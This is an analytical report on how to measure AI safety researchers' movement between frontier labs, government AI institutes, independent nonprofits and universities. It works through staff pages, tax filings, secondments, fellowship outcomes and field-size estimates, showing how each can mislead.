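Exit agreements may also affect what departing employees say, and so which of them journalists notice. Lazzaro described "intense non-disparagement agreements" that OpenAI had made employees sign, promising not to criticize the company. After the terms became public, OpenAI released most former staff from them in May 2024. Companies may still let departing employees keep vested shares only if they make such a promise, according to *为什么顶尖的AI研究员，开始纷纷叛逃自己所在的公司？* (2026) in the Chinese newsletter 不懂经, which drew on New York Magazine's interviews with eight former lab employees. US Senator Chuck Grassley has introduced a bill to protect AI whistleblowers and says that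 restrictive agreements have "a chilling effect" on them, according to Intelligibberish's *AI Safety Researchers Are Fleeing the Labs They Built* (2026).

People with a lot of shares at stake have more reason to leave quietly. Coxon told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that he had resigned two months before any of his Anthropic shares would have vested, so he had none to lose by speaking. A researcher with the same worries and four years of shares might sign an agreement and never appear on a list. Silence after a departure therefore doesn't show whether the person was content, though people often treat even a quiet exit as a signal, according to V2 Radio's *Do the latest AI resignations actually mean the world is in 'peril'?*

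## Movement into and out of government

Journalists rarely report on civil servants changing jobs, but governments publish headcounts for whole departments and career details for a few senior officials. A safety researcher at a government AI institute is usually counted in a department's total of several thousand people, and no public record gives their name.

### How many people the institutes employ

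The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) took on 23 researchers over a few months in its early days, according to its *Third progress report*. By June 2026 it had about 200 staff, more than 100 of them technical, according to its job advert *Director AISI*.

The European AI Office, which enforces the EU's AI Act, had over 140 staff shortly before August 2026. Pisonero Hernández reported in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office* that over 40 of them worked in its AI safety unit, most with technical backgrounds. The figures come from a European Commission reply to a member of the European Parliament. Counting the whole Office as safety staff gives a total more than three times as large as counting only the unit.

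The EU's AI Office planned to hire another 53 people, according to MLex's *EU’s AI Office seeks over 50 staff to support centralized operations*. The European Commission's *Job opportunities within the AI Office* (2026) estimates about 40 openings during 2027, if the budget allows, including jobs for lawyers and paralegals. It isn't clear whether these openings are among the 53 planned hires.

The US AI Safety Institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025, and by October 2026 it was called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* describes the center's duties but gives no staff numbers.

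When an organisation changes its name, career data can show moves that never happened. DSIT records show that the British government's register of interests for AISI's chair, Ian Hogarth, has three consecutive entries between June 2023 and December 2025, all for the same job at a body that changed its name. Anyone who treats each entry as a new employer would wrongly count two moves.

AISI belonged to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). In the year to March 2026, 12.8% of DSIT's core staff left the department and 6.3% left the civil service (DSIT, 2026). About half of those who left the department therefore seem to have moved to another part of government.

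Neither rate is a good guide to turnover at AISI, which made up only about 5% of the department. At the department's rate, AISI would have lost about 26 of its 200 people, but losing 80 would have raised the department's turnover by only about 1.5 percentage points. DSIT also published monthly headcounts and payroll costs, but only for the department as a whole. The government has since scrapped DSIT, according to UKTN's *AI Security Institute adds new executives to top team* (2026), so later figures may not be comparable.

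### Where AISI's leaders came from and went

The AI Security Institute (AISI)'s *About* page describes its technical staff as coming from industry, academic and nonprofit labs, but doesn't give the number from each. Its leaders' careers are easier to trace. Geoffrey Irving explains in *Why I joined AISI* that he led OpenAI's Reflection team and a DeepMind alignment team before becoming AISI's chief scientist, his first government job. AISI's *Careers* page now lists Irving and Yarin Gal, a former research director, as former employees, but doesn't show what either did next.

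| Person | Before | At AISI | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geoffrey Irving | OpenAI, then Google DeepMind | Chief scientist | Left; next employer not listed |
| Yarin Gal | University of Oxford | Research director | Left; next employer not listed |
| Nitarshan Rajkumar | Government policy adviser | Founding member | Left the civil service in August 2024 |
| Oliver Ilott | Not listed | Director | Director general at DSIT |
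| Adam Beaumont | GCHQ, an intelligence agency | Interim director | Returned to GCHQ in August 2026 |
| Jade Leung | OpenAI | Chief technology officer | AISI vice-chair, government adviser and part-time fellow at Stanford |

Rajkumar's departure made the news because he had helped create the institute (UKTN, *AI Safety Institute co-creator leaves civil service*, 2024). Ilott left AISI but stayed in government. Transformer's *UK AISI hires ex-GCHQ AI chief as interim director* reported that Beaumont had replaced him, and by June 2026 Ilott was the senior official in charge of emerging technology and AI at DSIT, where he was helping to recruit AISI's next leaders. A list of people who had left AISI would include him, though he had probably gained influence over AISI.

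Leung is harder to classify. The Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026) announced that she would give up her full-time roles at the end of September for personal reasons. She took up two new government roles, as AISI's vice-chair and as security adviser to the AI Taskforce, and a part-time fellowship at Stanford's Hoover Institution. Her main sector depends on how she divides her time, which the announcement doesn't give. Counting full-time equivalents would solve this problem, but nobody publishes the hours.

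Some people move from government to frontier labs. Elizabeth Kelly, the first director of the US AI Safety Institute, joined Anthropic in 2025. In September 2026 Matt Clifford, who designed the UK's AI strategy, resigned as chair of the Advanced Research and Invention Agency, a public research funder, after an MP raised a possible conflict of interest over his new role at Anthropic. He said he didn't want the role to distract from the agency's work, according to Times Higher Education's *Matt Clifford resigns as Aria chair over Anthropic role* (2026).

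Kelly and Clifford were both senior enough for their moves to attract attention, and neither was a technical safety researcher. Clifford also didn't work for a government AI institute, so a strict count would exclude him. These anecdotes can't show how many of AISI's technical staff have left for labs, or whether more people have moved from AISI to labs than the reverse.

Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report that the Trump administration planned to move three senior officials out of the American institute. The article was unusually detailed, but nobody had disclosed the officials' names, so it would be difficult to check later whether they moved. If they did, the institute lost three people who stayed in government.

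### How one secondment becomes two moves

In a secondment, an employer lends someone to another organization for a fixed period and expects them back. Beaumont's time at AISI followed that pattern, though UKTN doesn't call it a secondment. He wrote in *Our 2025 year in review* (Beaumont, 2025), at the end of 2025, that he had joined a few months earlier, and by the following August he was on his way back to GCHQ.

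A count of moves between employers would record two, from GCHQ to AISI and back, while a count of moves between sectors would record none because both are in government. If the analyst decides that his GCHQ work wasn't AI safety, the data would show him joining the field in 2025 and leaving it in 2026.

Secondments from outside government are harder to count. Suppose a university lends a researcher to AISI from March 2025 to September 2026 and keeps paying her. The university's payroll would show no move. Her LinkedIn profile would probably show two, and so would snapshots taken every January, which would place her at the university in 2025, at AISI in 2026 and back at the university in 2027. A study ending in mid-2026 would find only her move to AISI and report a net gain for government.

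Regular secondments can also make an institute look worse at keeping staff than it is. A hypothetical institute might have 90 permanent researchers and ten on one-year secondments. If eight permanent researchers leave during the year and all ten secondees go home as agreed, attrition is 18% overall but 9% among permanent staff.

The simplest solution is to record the home employer as well as the host, and to count a move only if the person doesn't go back. The institutes' recruiting pages don't give the information this requires. AISI mentions secondments and consulting contracts there only to warn that benefits may differ. The American institute has offered guest researcher arrangements alongside federal jobs, according to NIST's *Express Interest in Working With CAISI*. DSIT's staff numbers leave out employees on loan to other organizations, so lending someone out reduces the headcount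 even though nobody has resigned.

### Fellowships that place people in government

Some fellowships resemble secondments because fellows work in a government office while another organisation pays them. TechCongress places technologists with members and committees of the US Congress. The Horizon Fellowship places people in federal agencies, congressional offices and think tanks. The share of fellows working in government during a programme reflects where the programme places them, so its effect on careers can be measured only from the jobs they hold afterwards.

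A hypothetical programme puts 20 people in congressional offices for a year. Three months after it ends, ten work in government, including six in the offices that hosted them. Four work at think tanks, and six work at companies or universities. Two years later, seven of the ten in government are still there, and one of the other ten participants has joined them.

| Measure | Fellows (of 20) | Share |
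|---|---|---|
| In government during the fellowship | 20 | 100% |
| In government three months afterwards | 10 | 50% |
| In government or a think tank three months afterwards | 14 | 70% |
| In government two years later | 8 | 40% |
| In government at both dates | 7 | 35% |

The programme could truthfully advertise any of these figures. Its placement rate into government is 50%, and the retention rate among those ten people is 70%.

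GovAI's fellows do research at GovAI, and any job in government comes later. Talos tries to place its fellows with employers in European AI policy, so an analyst would have to check whether a fellow's job was part of the programme. An analyst could calculate the share of each group that entered government from Clay's profiles of 118 GovAI fellows and 62 Talos fellows, but Clay published no breakdown by sector.

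People who work in government may also spend little of their time on AI safety. A fellow who stays in a congressional office might spend one day a week on AI and the rest on broadband or patents. A programme that trains people for public service could reasonably count that fellow as a success, even though a strict definition of the AI safety field would exclude them.

### What the rules on later jobs record

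British civil servants who leave for outside jobs are subject to the business appointment rules, which are meant to stop them and their new employers from exploiting inside knowledge. The rules apply for up to two years after senior civil servants leave and up to one year after more junior staff leave. Leavers review the policy with a manager to find out whether they need to apply for permission.

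DSIT received 33 applications in 2025–26 and approved all of them, 12 with conditions. It reported no breaches.

| Grade | Applications | Approved with conditions | Rules last up to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Senior civil service, pay band 2 | 3 | 3 | Two years |
| Senior civil service, pay band 1 | 7 | 4 | Two years |
| Grade 6 | 7 | 2 | One year |
| Grade 7 | 8 | 2 | One year |
| Senior executive officer | 8 | 1 | One year |

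These figures cover the whole department, including staff who did not work on AI, and capture only a small part of its departures. If 6.3% of core staff left the civil service, that was probably a little over 200 people, so about one leaver in seven applied. Even among senior civil servants there were 21 exits and only ten applications, though an exit and its application may fall in different years.

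The department publishes its advice on individual applications only for senior staff and for special advisers, who are political appointees. It reports the other 23 applicants only as counts in a table. A research engineer who left AISI for Anthropic would most likely be one of those 23, if they had to apply at all.

Most of AISI's technical staff are probably too junior to appear in the published records. The department had 208 senior civil servants across all its work in March 2026, and AISI alone had over 100 technical staff. If the department published the sectors of all 33 applicants' new employers, grouped to protect privacy, readers could at least see whether many former officials were going to AI companies.

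Records of people joining government have a similar gap. AISI has hired some specialists without the open competition that civil service jobs normally require. The Civil Service Commission's *Supporting urgent and specialist recruitment to meet a government priority* (2026) explains that AISI wanted to compete for people who expected to start work about a week after applying. The Commission let AISI hire a small number under agreed conditions, then expanded the scheme. The Commission publishes such appointments only at pay band 2 and above.

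Only 49 people in the entire department were at that level in March 2026. Even if all 49 had been technical specialists at AISI, more than half of AISI's technical staff would have been below it. The published list is therefore a poor way to find out how many researchers AISI has hired from labs.

### Contracts, pay and citizenship

The civil service can hire people without competition for up to two years to meet an urgent need, according to *Civil Servants* (Gould, 2025), a minister's answer to a question in Parliament. A researcher who leaves AISI after two years may therefore have reached the end of a contract rather than resigned, and a LinkedIn profile won't show which. Frontier labs also have fixed-term staff, so a comparison of attrition rates would need to separate them from permanent staff at both AISI and the labs.

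The European AI Office's new contracts last one year and can be extended to a total of six. If it hired 40 people in 2027 and they all stayed as long as they could, retention would be 100% until 2033, when all 40 would have to leave or find another kind of post. Studies published in 2032 and 2034 would therefore reach opposite conclusions about staff loyalty.

The European Court of Auditors has warned that using too many temporary staff can put continuity at risk across the EU's institutions. Agence Europe's *European Court of Auditors warns against risk of excessive use* reports that contract and temporary staff made up 34% of the institutions' workforce in 2023. The warning was general, but it would apply fairly strongly to the AI Office, which needs years of experience with the companies it regulates.

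AISI's adverts for its director and chief research officer give expected but non-binding stays of three years and one year respectively. The two lead the institute as equals, but the director's pay range was £100,000 to £162,500, while the AI Security Institute's *Chief Research Officer* advert offered £230,000 to £240,000. The government was evidently willing to pay a leading researcher well above its usual rate, even though it didn't expect them to stay long.

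Other technical staff receive a "technical talent allowance" on top of base salary. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, think AISI has been good at attracting technical talent despite paying less than the private sector. The growth in its technical staff supports this view, but staff totals don't count departures, so they can't show whether pay later drives people out.

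Citizenship and residence rules limit who can move into government. AISI can hire people of almost any nationality for technical work and sponsor their visas, though some jobs need security clearance. The usual clearances require at least two years of recent residence in the UK, and the highest level usually requires ten. In the US, an advert for an AI research scientist required citizenship, according to NIST. The European AI Office's call for applicants was open only to EU citizens, who also had to pass a test and know a second EU language.

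These citizenship rules affect how to interpret net flows. Suppose 100 researchers at American labs would like to work for the American institute, but only the 40 who are US citizens are eligible. If four of those citizens move, that is 4% of those interested but 10% of those eligible. Most private employers have no such rule, so moving from government to a lab is less restricted than moving back, and a net flow towards labs could appear even if researchers liked both equally.

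Politics can also force people out of government. In early 2025 the Trump administration dismissed large numbers of federal employees who were still on probation, which generally covers the first year or two in a job. The American institute was about a year old, so many of its staff were probably at risk. A dismissed researcher who then joined a lab would be counted as moving from government to a lab, even if they had wanted to stay. Analysts should separate these dismissals from resignations, as with the researchers OpenAI dismissed.

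## Whether people stay in independent organizations

DSIT publishes the share of its staff who leave each year. The best-known independent safety organizations, METR, Apollo Research, Redwood Research, FAR.AI and GovAI, don't seem to publish anything similar. Outsiders can work out rough retention rates for some of them from old staff pages and tax filings, but the results vary a great deal with the method.

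These organizations report hiring in more detail than departures in their own updates. METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) describes researchers recruited from top doctoral programmes, contractors who became full-time staff and a new chief operating officer. Apollo Research's *18-month update* (2024) reports five full-time hires in six months. Neither account of hiring mentions anyone leaving. METR's job advert *Head of People* does, however, list retention as one of the role's goals.

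Growth figures don't help much either, because they don't show how many people left. Apollo Research (2024), for example, reported growing from 7 to 15 full-time equivalents in about eight months.

### Comparing old staff pages

The simplest way to measure retention is to check how many people on one staff list are still on a later one. Apollo Research named eight starting members when it launched in May 2023. In July 2026, three of them were still on its staff page: Marius Hobbhahn, Chris Akin and Jérémy Scheurer. It retained 38% of them over about three years, equivalent to losing 27% a year.

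A different starting date gives a much higher retention rate. A copy of Apollo Research's *Team* page from January 2026 lists 21 staff by name, and 20 of them were still there in July (95%). At that pace, Apollo would lose about 9% of its staff in a year. With a group this small, one more departure would have lowered the six-month rate to 90%.

Both rates are correct. The higher one mostly covers people who joined after the launch, over a period too short for many to have left. It also excludes everyone who left before January. Apollo Research's undated job advert, *Evals Research Scientist / Engineer*, lists an evaluations team of eleven. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Nix Goldowsky-Dill, had gone by the January copy.

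Balesni went to OpenAI, which later dismissed him. Another founder, Lee Sharkey, now works at Goodfire, according to MATS's *Lee Sharkey* profile. Goodfire is a company that studies how models work internally and isn't a frontier lab, so whether he left the sector depends on whether Goodfire counts as an independent safety organization.

Stored copies of a page can also be wrong or incomplete. Two copies of METR's staff page were saved two days apart in November 2026. The earlier copy lists 27 technical staff, and the later one lists 25, plus one more person in operations. Two researchers may have left that week, but the earlier copy came from METR's old web address, which may have been showing an outdated version.

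Both copies also have headings for leadership and policy staff with no names under them. An analyst who treated missing names as departures would conclude that METR's founder, Beth Barnes, had left.

### What tax filings record

Most American nonprofits above a certain size must file a Form 990 with the tax authority every year, and the news organization ProPublica republishes the main figures. The form gives the number of employees, along with the names and pay of all directors and officers, key employees, and the five highest-paid other employees who earn more than $100,000.

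The employee count on a nonprofit's tax return includes everyone employed at any time in the calendar year, so it doesn't show how many people stayed. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* (2025) reports 28 employees for 2024. For example, a nonprofit with 28 posts and no turnover would report that number, and so would one with 20 posts that replaced eight people during the year. Intellispect's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute Inc* gives 32 for 2022, but presents it as the headcount in December.

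People can also drop off the list of names without leaving. ProPublica's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute Inc* shows Duncan Sabien on MIRI's list in 2022, off it in 2023 and back on it in 2024. He probably never left. MIRI paid him $158,459 in 2022, and the lowest-paid non-officer on the 2023 list earned $159,950, so on the same pay he would have ranked just too low to appear.

The same person can also appear under different names in different records. METR founder Beth Barnes is listed as Elizabeth Barnes in ProPublica's *Model Evaluation And Threat Research*, and the Harold Broadley in that filing is probably the Thomas Broadley on METR's staff page. Automatic name matching would count two false departures and two false arrivals.

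Some websites match people across organizations. Siviq's *Tao Lin* links a Redwood employee in 2022 to a METR employee in 2024, but warns that it may have merged people who share a name. Siviq also lists $84,127 of Lin's 2024 pay as benefits, while ProPublica lists it as pay from a related organization, so an analyst who relied on Siviq would miss the second employer.

The filings also arrive late. MIRI signed its return for 2024 in November 2025, so if a researcher left in January 2024, a published list might not reflect it until almost two years later.

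### Nine people at Redwood

Redwood Research, a Berkeley nonprofit that studies how to keep untrustworthy AI systems under control, is a good case because its filings often give the month someone left. It had 38 employees in 2022, according to Intellispect's *Redwood Research Group Inc*. The 2022 filing names nine people who were paid, and readers can look for them in the next two filings through ProPublica's *Redwood Research Group Inc*.

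| Paid by Redwood in 2022 | What later filings show | People |
|---|---|---|
| Ryan Greenblatt, Michael Shlegeris | Still paid by Redwood in 2024 | 2 |
| Nathaniel Thomas, James Bregan, William Zito | Partly paid by a related organization in 2023; no pay from Redwood in 2024 | 3 |
| Daniel Ziegler, Evgenia Nitishinskaya | Left in June and July 2023 | 2 |
| Tao Lin | Not listed in 2023; paid by METR in 2024 | 1 |
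| Timothy Bauman | Not listed in 2023 or 2024 | 1 |

Redwood was still paying two of the nine in 2024, a retention rate of 22% over two years. Thomas and Bregan remained as unpaid officers, so counting anyone with a formal role raises the rate to 44%. If the three people who moved to the related organization were still there in 2024, counting them as retained along with the two paid staff gives 56%. Adding Lin, who moved to another independent organization, brings retention in the sector to at least 67%.

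Bauman could in principle have stayed at Redwood in 2023 and dropped off the list because others earned more. That doesn't explain Bauman's absence from the list in 2024, because Redwood spent only $136,144 on non-executive salaries that year, down from almost $4 million in 2022. Part of that drop is presumably due to staff moving to the related organization.

Even 56% is well below the two-year retention rates that SignalFire reported for frontier labs, but those rates cover new recruits across a whole company, while these nine were mostly senior people at a nonprofit that was splitting up. The nine were also selected by rank and pay, and made up less than a quarter of Redwood's 2022 staff.

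The later filings list three more technical staff who left: Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill and Kshitij Sachan in 2023, and Fabien Roger in 2024. With Ziegler, Nitishinskaya, Lin and Bauman, that makes seven technical departures. Two of the seven went to other independent organizations (Lin to METR and Goldowsky-Dill, apparently, to Apollo). Ziegler, Sachan and Roger later worked at Anthropic. The filings don't show what Nitishinskaya and Bauman did next.

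Greenblatt has since appeared among METR's technical staff too, and Jean-Stanislas Denain also moved from one independent organization to another. Epoch AI's *We're a team of scientists investigating the future of AI* listed him as a senior researcher in March 2026, and METR's page listed him by November.

### British company accounts

Organizations registered as companies in the UK report their average number of employees each year. The public register also gives the dates on which directors joined and left, but neither lists ordinary employees by name.

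Accounts for a British company may also leave out staff employed by its foreign affiliates. In *Apollo Update May 2026* (2026), Apollo Research announced an office in San Francisco and said it could arrange internal transfers. A researcher who moved there from London might disappear from the British figures while keeping the same job. Accounts can therefore help check an organization's size, but calculating a retention rate for its researchers also requires a list of names from another source.

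### When the organization leaves its staff

When an organization closes, its retention rate falls to zero even if its staff wanted to stay. In April 2024 the University of Oxford closed the Future of Humanity Institute, where many early AI safety researchers had worked. The faculty that housed it had frozen hiring and fundraising in 2020 and decided in late 2023 not to renew the remaining contracts. The institute belonged to a university, so its closure shouldn't count toward a retention rate for independent organizations. But the distinction between losing a job to a closure and choosing to leave applies to independent organizations too.

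A team can close while the organization survives. In 2024, MIRI parted ways with its agent foundations team, which worked on the mathematical theory of intelligent agents, and the team's members planned to continue as independent researchers. MIRI's filing for that year doesn't show how much its staff shrank as a result, because the 28 employees it lists include anyone who left during the year.

Sometimes a line of research moves with its leader. At the end of 2024, Sharkey led an interpretability team at Apollo that was developing a way to break a model's parameters into simple parts. His team at Goodfire now works on closely related methods. If several colleagues moved with him, counting each move separately would make one decision about where to do the research look like several people independently losing interest in Apollo.

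A change in an organization's legal structure can make staff who stayed appear to have left. METR separated from the Alignment Research Center, another safety nonprofit, and six people in METR's 2024 filing also received pay from a related organization that year. Apollo began under a sponsor, Rethink Priorities, and became a public benefit corporation in 2026. Public benefit corporations don't file Form 990, so Apollo's staff would disappear from any data based on those forms.

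Closures, transfers to a successor organization and dismissals each need their own code in the data. A retention rate calculated from resignations alone would then show whether people chose to stay. A rate that counts all departures would still matter to a funder, since research stops when a team closes even if everyone on it wanted to continue.

### Is independent research a job or a gap between jobs?

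Many researchers without an employer are trying to join an organization. The best evidence about them comes from MATS, which followed up with the 36 scholars in its April to July 2024 extension about five months after it ended. Of these, 18 answered a survey or gave an interview.

MATS published percentages, which are easier to judge as numbers of people:

| Situation about five months later | Share | People (of 18) |
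|---|---|---|
| Independent research | 33% | 6 |
| Doctorate | 22% | 4 |
| No job yet | 17% | 3 |
| Technical safety organization | 6% | 1 |
| Building skills in industry, outside AI safety | 6% | 1 |
| Not in MATS's summary | 17% | 3 |

Eleven scholars, or 61% of those who responded, worked full-time on AI safety, and another four did some related work. Eighteen scholars didn't respond, so the true share could be anywhere from 31%, if none of them worked full-time in the field, to 81%, if all of them did.

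The count of one person at a safety organization is probably too low. MATS mentions one scholar who co-founded an organization, Decode Research, and says elsewhere that about 17%, or three people, found work at established organizations. It doesn't specify how many of those three were at safety organizations.

MATS reports that most scholars had hoped to join a frontier lab, but it found no clear case of someone who planned to join one and succeeded. Several tried and failed, and one person joined a lab but in a technical role outside safety. The low number at labs therefore isn't evidence that these researchers preferred to be independent. Five months is also a short time to find a job, so the result is consistent with the 80% that MATS reports for its older alumni.

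Independent research looks like a temporary stage for most of this group. Most scholars who were considering it worried about its stability. Some were concerned about depending on grants and paying for computing time, and some wondered whether another round of MATS was their best realistic option. They had generally needed a time-limited grant from the Long-Term Future Fund or Open Philanthropy to join the extension.

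The main reason for doubt is that independent researchers were nearly as common among older alumni. They made up 29% of respondents to the 2024 survey, some of whom had finished the programme about two years earlier. But similar shares at two dates don't show how long anyone stays independent. If six people in each cohort start out independent, a survey soon after each cohort finishes will count six, whether they all find jobs within a year or stay independent for years.

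MATS could answer this for the 2024 group by contacting the same 18 people again, starting with the six independent researchers, but it doesn't seem to have published such a follow-up. If four of the six now worked at safety organizations, independent research would have been a route into the sector for them, whereas the scarcity of paid jobs in 2024 would look more harmful if four had gone to labs or left the field.

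### Scarce senior staff

Employers describe a shortage of researchers, which seems at odds with these scholars' difficulty finding work. In late 2025, John Teichman interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders for MATS, at labs, nonprofits, think tanks, companies and government bodies. He found that technical organizations had plenty of talented junior applicants but too few senior researchers to supervise them.

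The shortage of supervisors limits hiring even when an organization has money. Each senior researcher can supervise only a few people well, so employers look for recruits who can work independently from the start. Because a bad hire would use up scarce supervision, they rely heavily on references from people they trust. Some employers also found three-month fellowship projects too short to show whether a fellow could do good research without close guidance.

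Managers expected AI tools to make the problem worse for beginners. Experienced engineers can spot badly designed AI-written code that junior engineers often accept. The organizations expected that within two to five years they would need fewer juniors to carry out technical work and more people with the judgement to choose good research directions.

It would be easy to conclude that senior staff are scarce because they have left for frontier labs, and some certainly have. But fast growth would produce the same shortage without a single departure. Suppose the field doubles in size every year and nobody ever leaves. Three years ago it was an eighth of its present size, so at most one person in eight has three years of experience in it, and each of them would have seven less experienced colleagues. (The growth rate is invented.)

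MATS calls the interviews a synthesis of impressions, not a quantitative study, and gives no figures for departures. Telling the two explanations apart would require employers to report how many senior people they had a year ago, how many of those left and where they went. If hardly any left, training more people would eventually fix the shortage, but if many left for labs, new senior staff might follow them.

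The evidence that people leave independent organizations over pay is weaker than it first appears, although pay is the obvious reason to expect departures. Apollo reported in 2024 that limited funding had hurt its ability to "hire and retain talent", and that some people had taken jobs in industry instead because it couldn't make offers quickly enough or match the salaries they expected. These seem to have been mostly candidates who never joined, so they would not lower a retention rate. In December 2024, Apollo still wanted to pay "less uncompetitive salaries".

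METR describes its base salaries as competitive with those at top AI labs, and in August 2026 it was offering up to $503,000 for open posts, according to 金融界's *年薪50万美元都招不到人，AI安全行业陷入人才短缺困境* (2026), a summary of a Business Insider report. Its offers may still be lower overall, because base salaries leave out company shares, which can be worth a great deal at a lab. Barnes said that the supply of talent now limits METR's growth, and that it could raise the money to grow many times larger than its 35 people.

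The best-paid person in Redwood's 2022 filing, who earned more than Redwood's chief executive does now, left in June 2023. One case can't show how much pay matters, but it suggests that people can leave an organization for reasons other than pay.

No field-wide survey from 2025 or 2026 appears to ask AI safety researchers who employs them and whether they intend to move. Such a survey would be cheap, but answers about intentions would need to be interpreted cautiously. When 16 scholars described their plans at the end of the 2024 MATS extension, their median confidence in those plans was 6.5 out of 10, and relatively few of the scholars MATS could follow up with had achieved their first or second choice. Asking people where they worked a year ago would be more reliable and would record actual moves between sectors.

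## How many people work on AI safety in each sector

No survey covers the whole field, so counting AI safety researchers by sector means listing the organizations and estimating the staff of each. The most detailed attempt, Stephen McAleese's *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*, estimates that the field had about 1,100 full-time equivalents (FTEs) in September 2025, with about 600 in technical research and 500 in non-technical work such as policy, governance and advocacy. In 2022 he had estimated 300 and 100, respectively.

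### McAleese's list of organizations

McAleese found organizations through Google searches and Gemini Deep Research, an AI tool that searches the web. Kidd also gave him some data from MATS. For each organization, McAleese looked at the staff page, LinkedIn and the people associated with its research, then made what he calls "an intuitive guess" at how many people there worked on AI safety. Where only some of the non-technical staff did, he guessed the fraction as well.

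The technical list totals 629 FTEs, 604 of them at organizations that are still active. The first version gave a total of 645 and listed Apart Research twice, with 10 and 40 FTEs. McAleese removed the duplicate after a reader noticed it, and Apart now has one row with 30 FTEs. The non-technical table totals 489 FTEs.

His numbers for small organizations look accurate. He gives METR 31 technical FTEs and Apollo Research 19, and their staff pages list similar numbers. The big employers are harder to count. He gives Google DeepMind 30, while one reader thought its safety team had more than 40 people. He gives Anthropic 40, but Anthropic appears to have hired about 70 people from its own fellowship for safety work since early 2025.

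McAleese told another reader, who was surprised by how small the lab figures were, that he had worked partly from the labs' research agendas and publications. He counted teams that worked full-time on technical safety or on interpretability, the study of what goes on inside models. He accepted that he could be underestimating labs that were growing quickly, and that many other staff might work on safety some of the time. This method will tend to understate the labs' share of the field, because a research agenda doesn't list everyone at a lab the way a staff page does at a nonprofit.

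### Every organization at its present size

McAleese plotted the number of people in the field for each year from 2010 to 2025. An exponential curve fitted the technical side best, with organizations growing by 24% a year and FTEs by 21%. He used a straight line for the non-technical side and describes it as growth of about 30% a year. But the percentage growth rate of a straight line falls as the field grows, because adding 50 people a year is 50% growth for a field of 100 and 10% for a field of 500. The 30% must be some kind of average, and the rate by 2025 would be lower than that.

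The yearly figures have a more serious problem, because McAleese had no past staff numbers and assumed that each organization had always been its 2025 size. He therefore counts 30 safety researchers at DeepMind in 2010, the year it was founded. A reader who was around in 2015 guessed that at most 30 people worldwide were working on extreme risks from AI at the time, while McAleese's graph shows about 50. McAleese agreed that his figure was too high and said the reason was his assumption of constant staff sizes.

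Applying the assumption to his table of technical organizations gives the following history:

| Year | Technical FTEs | In frontier labs | Labs' share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 56 | 30 | 54% |
| 2020 | 154 | 45 | 29% |
| 2022 | 386 | 85 | 22% |
| 2025 | 604 | 90 | 15% |

The apparent shift of safety research from labs to other sectors may only reflect when the organizations were founded. The labs on the list are mostly older than the nonprofits, so their current staff are counted from earlier years. If DeepMind had five safety researchers in 2015 (an invented number), the labs' share that year would have been 16%, almost the same as in 2025.

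The series also omits individual moves. If a researcher left Redwood Research for Anthropic in 2023, the series places that person at Anthropic from 2021, when the company began. It can't show shifts between sectors because it records only organizations opening and closing.

The totals also don't show recent hiring by existing organizations. The technical total rises by only 24 between 2024 and 2025, which is the combined staff of the five listed organizations that began in 2025. When one reader thought the curve was flattening, McAleese replied that it was only September and that more organizations would appear by the end of the year. That is true, but adding them still wouldn't show hiring by organizations that already existed.

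Overestimating headcounts in the early years makes growth look slower than it was. Growth from 56 people in 2015 to 604 in 2025 is 27% a year, but from the reader's figure of 30 people it is 35%. Another reader contrasted McAleese's growth rates with capabilities research, which seemed to be growing by 30% to 40% a year. The assumption about past sizes could explain that whole difference, so the difference isn't good evidence that safety is falling behind.

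In 2022, McAleese instead assumed that each organization began with one person and added the same number of people every year. He thinks this may be more realistic, though it would be wrong for an organization that grows quickly and then stops. The 2022 model predicted 484 active technical FTEs for 2025, about 20% below his new estimate. Comparing the two is a weak test of the model because the new estimate is also a set of guesses and covers more organizations.

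### Who is missing from the list

Several readers objected that McAleese had counted people at AI safety organizations rather than everyone who works on AI safety. Some academics work almost entirely on AI safety but don't describe their groups as AI safety groups. A researcher at CHAI, the Berkeley centre, estimated that it had about 18 technical FTEs; McAleese had counted 10. McAleese agreed that his total was only a proxy for the size of the field. Other readers pointed to dozens of missing organizations and suggested looking at Chinese research institutes.

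Some of his figures are probably too high. He listed 25 non-technical FTEs at the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, a Cambridge research centre. Someone at the centre replied that perhaps a quarter of its work was relevant, since it also covers ethics and the humanities. That would be about six FTEs.

A reader raised a more general objection after noticing that McAleese's revisions always went upwards. In 2022 McAleese estimated that fewer than 50 technical researchers were working in 2016, but by 2025 his estimate for 2016 had risen to more than 100. The reader argued that if each new count includes people the last one missed, the current count may also be too low, and the true number could be 50% to 100% higher. That would mean roughly 900 to 1,200 technical FTEs.

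McAleese gave two reasons for the revisions. He had added more organizations, which supports the reader's argument. He had also started counting every organization at its current size in earlier years, which raises the old figures even though he identified no additional people. A correction of 50% to 100% therefore relies on a pattern of upward revisions that is partly an artefact of his method, though the examples of CHAI and Anthropic suggest that the count is too low.

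Google Scholar profiles, which don't depend on the list, also suggest growth. McAleese found 45 people with "AI governance" among their research interests in 2022 and over 300 in 2025. Researchers choose these labels themselves, so some of the increase may come from people relabelling work they were already doing.

### How the sector shares depend on definitions

McAleese's tables group organizations by topic. Grouping them by sector instead gives these totals:

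| Sector | Technical | Non-technical | Both | Share of both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier labs | 90 | 20 | 110 | 10% |
| Independent organizations | 332 | 331 | 663 | 61% |
| Universities | 131 | 53 | 184 | 17% |
| Government | 51 | 85 | 136 | 12% |
| Total | 604 | 489 | 1,093 | 100% |

The independent row includes think tanks, campaign groups, the funder Open Philanthropy, commercial start-ups such as Goodfire, and about 83 FTEs at organizations that run fellowships, research sprints or shared offices. The labs' non-technical figure consists of 10 people each at OpenAI and DeepMind and none at Anthropic, although Anthropic certainly has policy staff. McAleese told a reader that he would add more labs.

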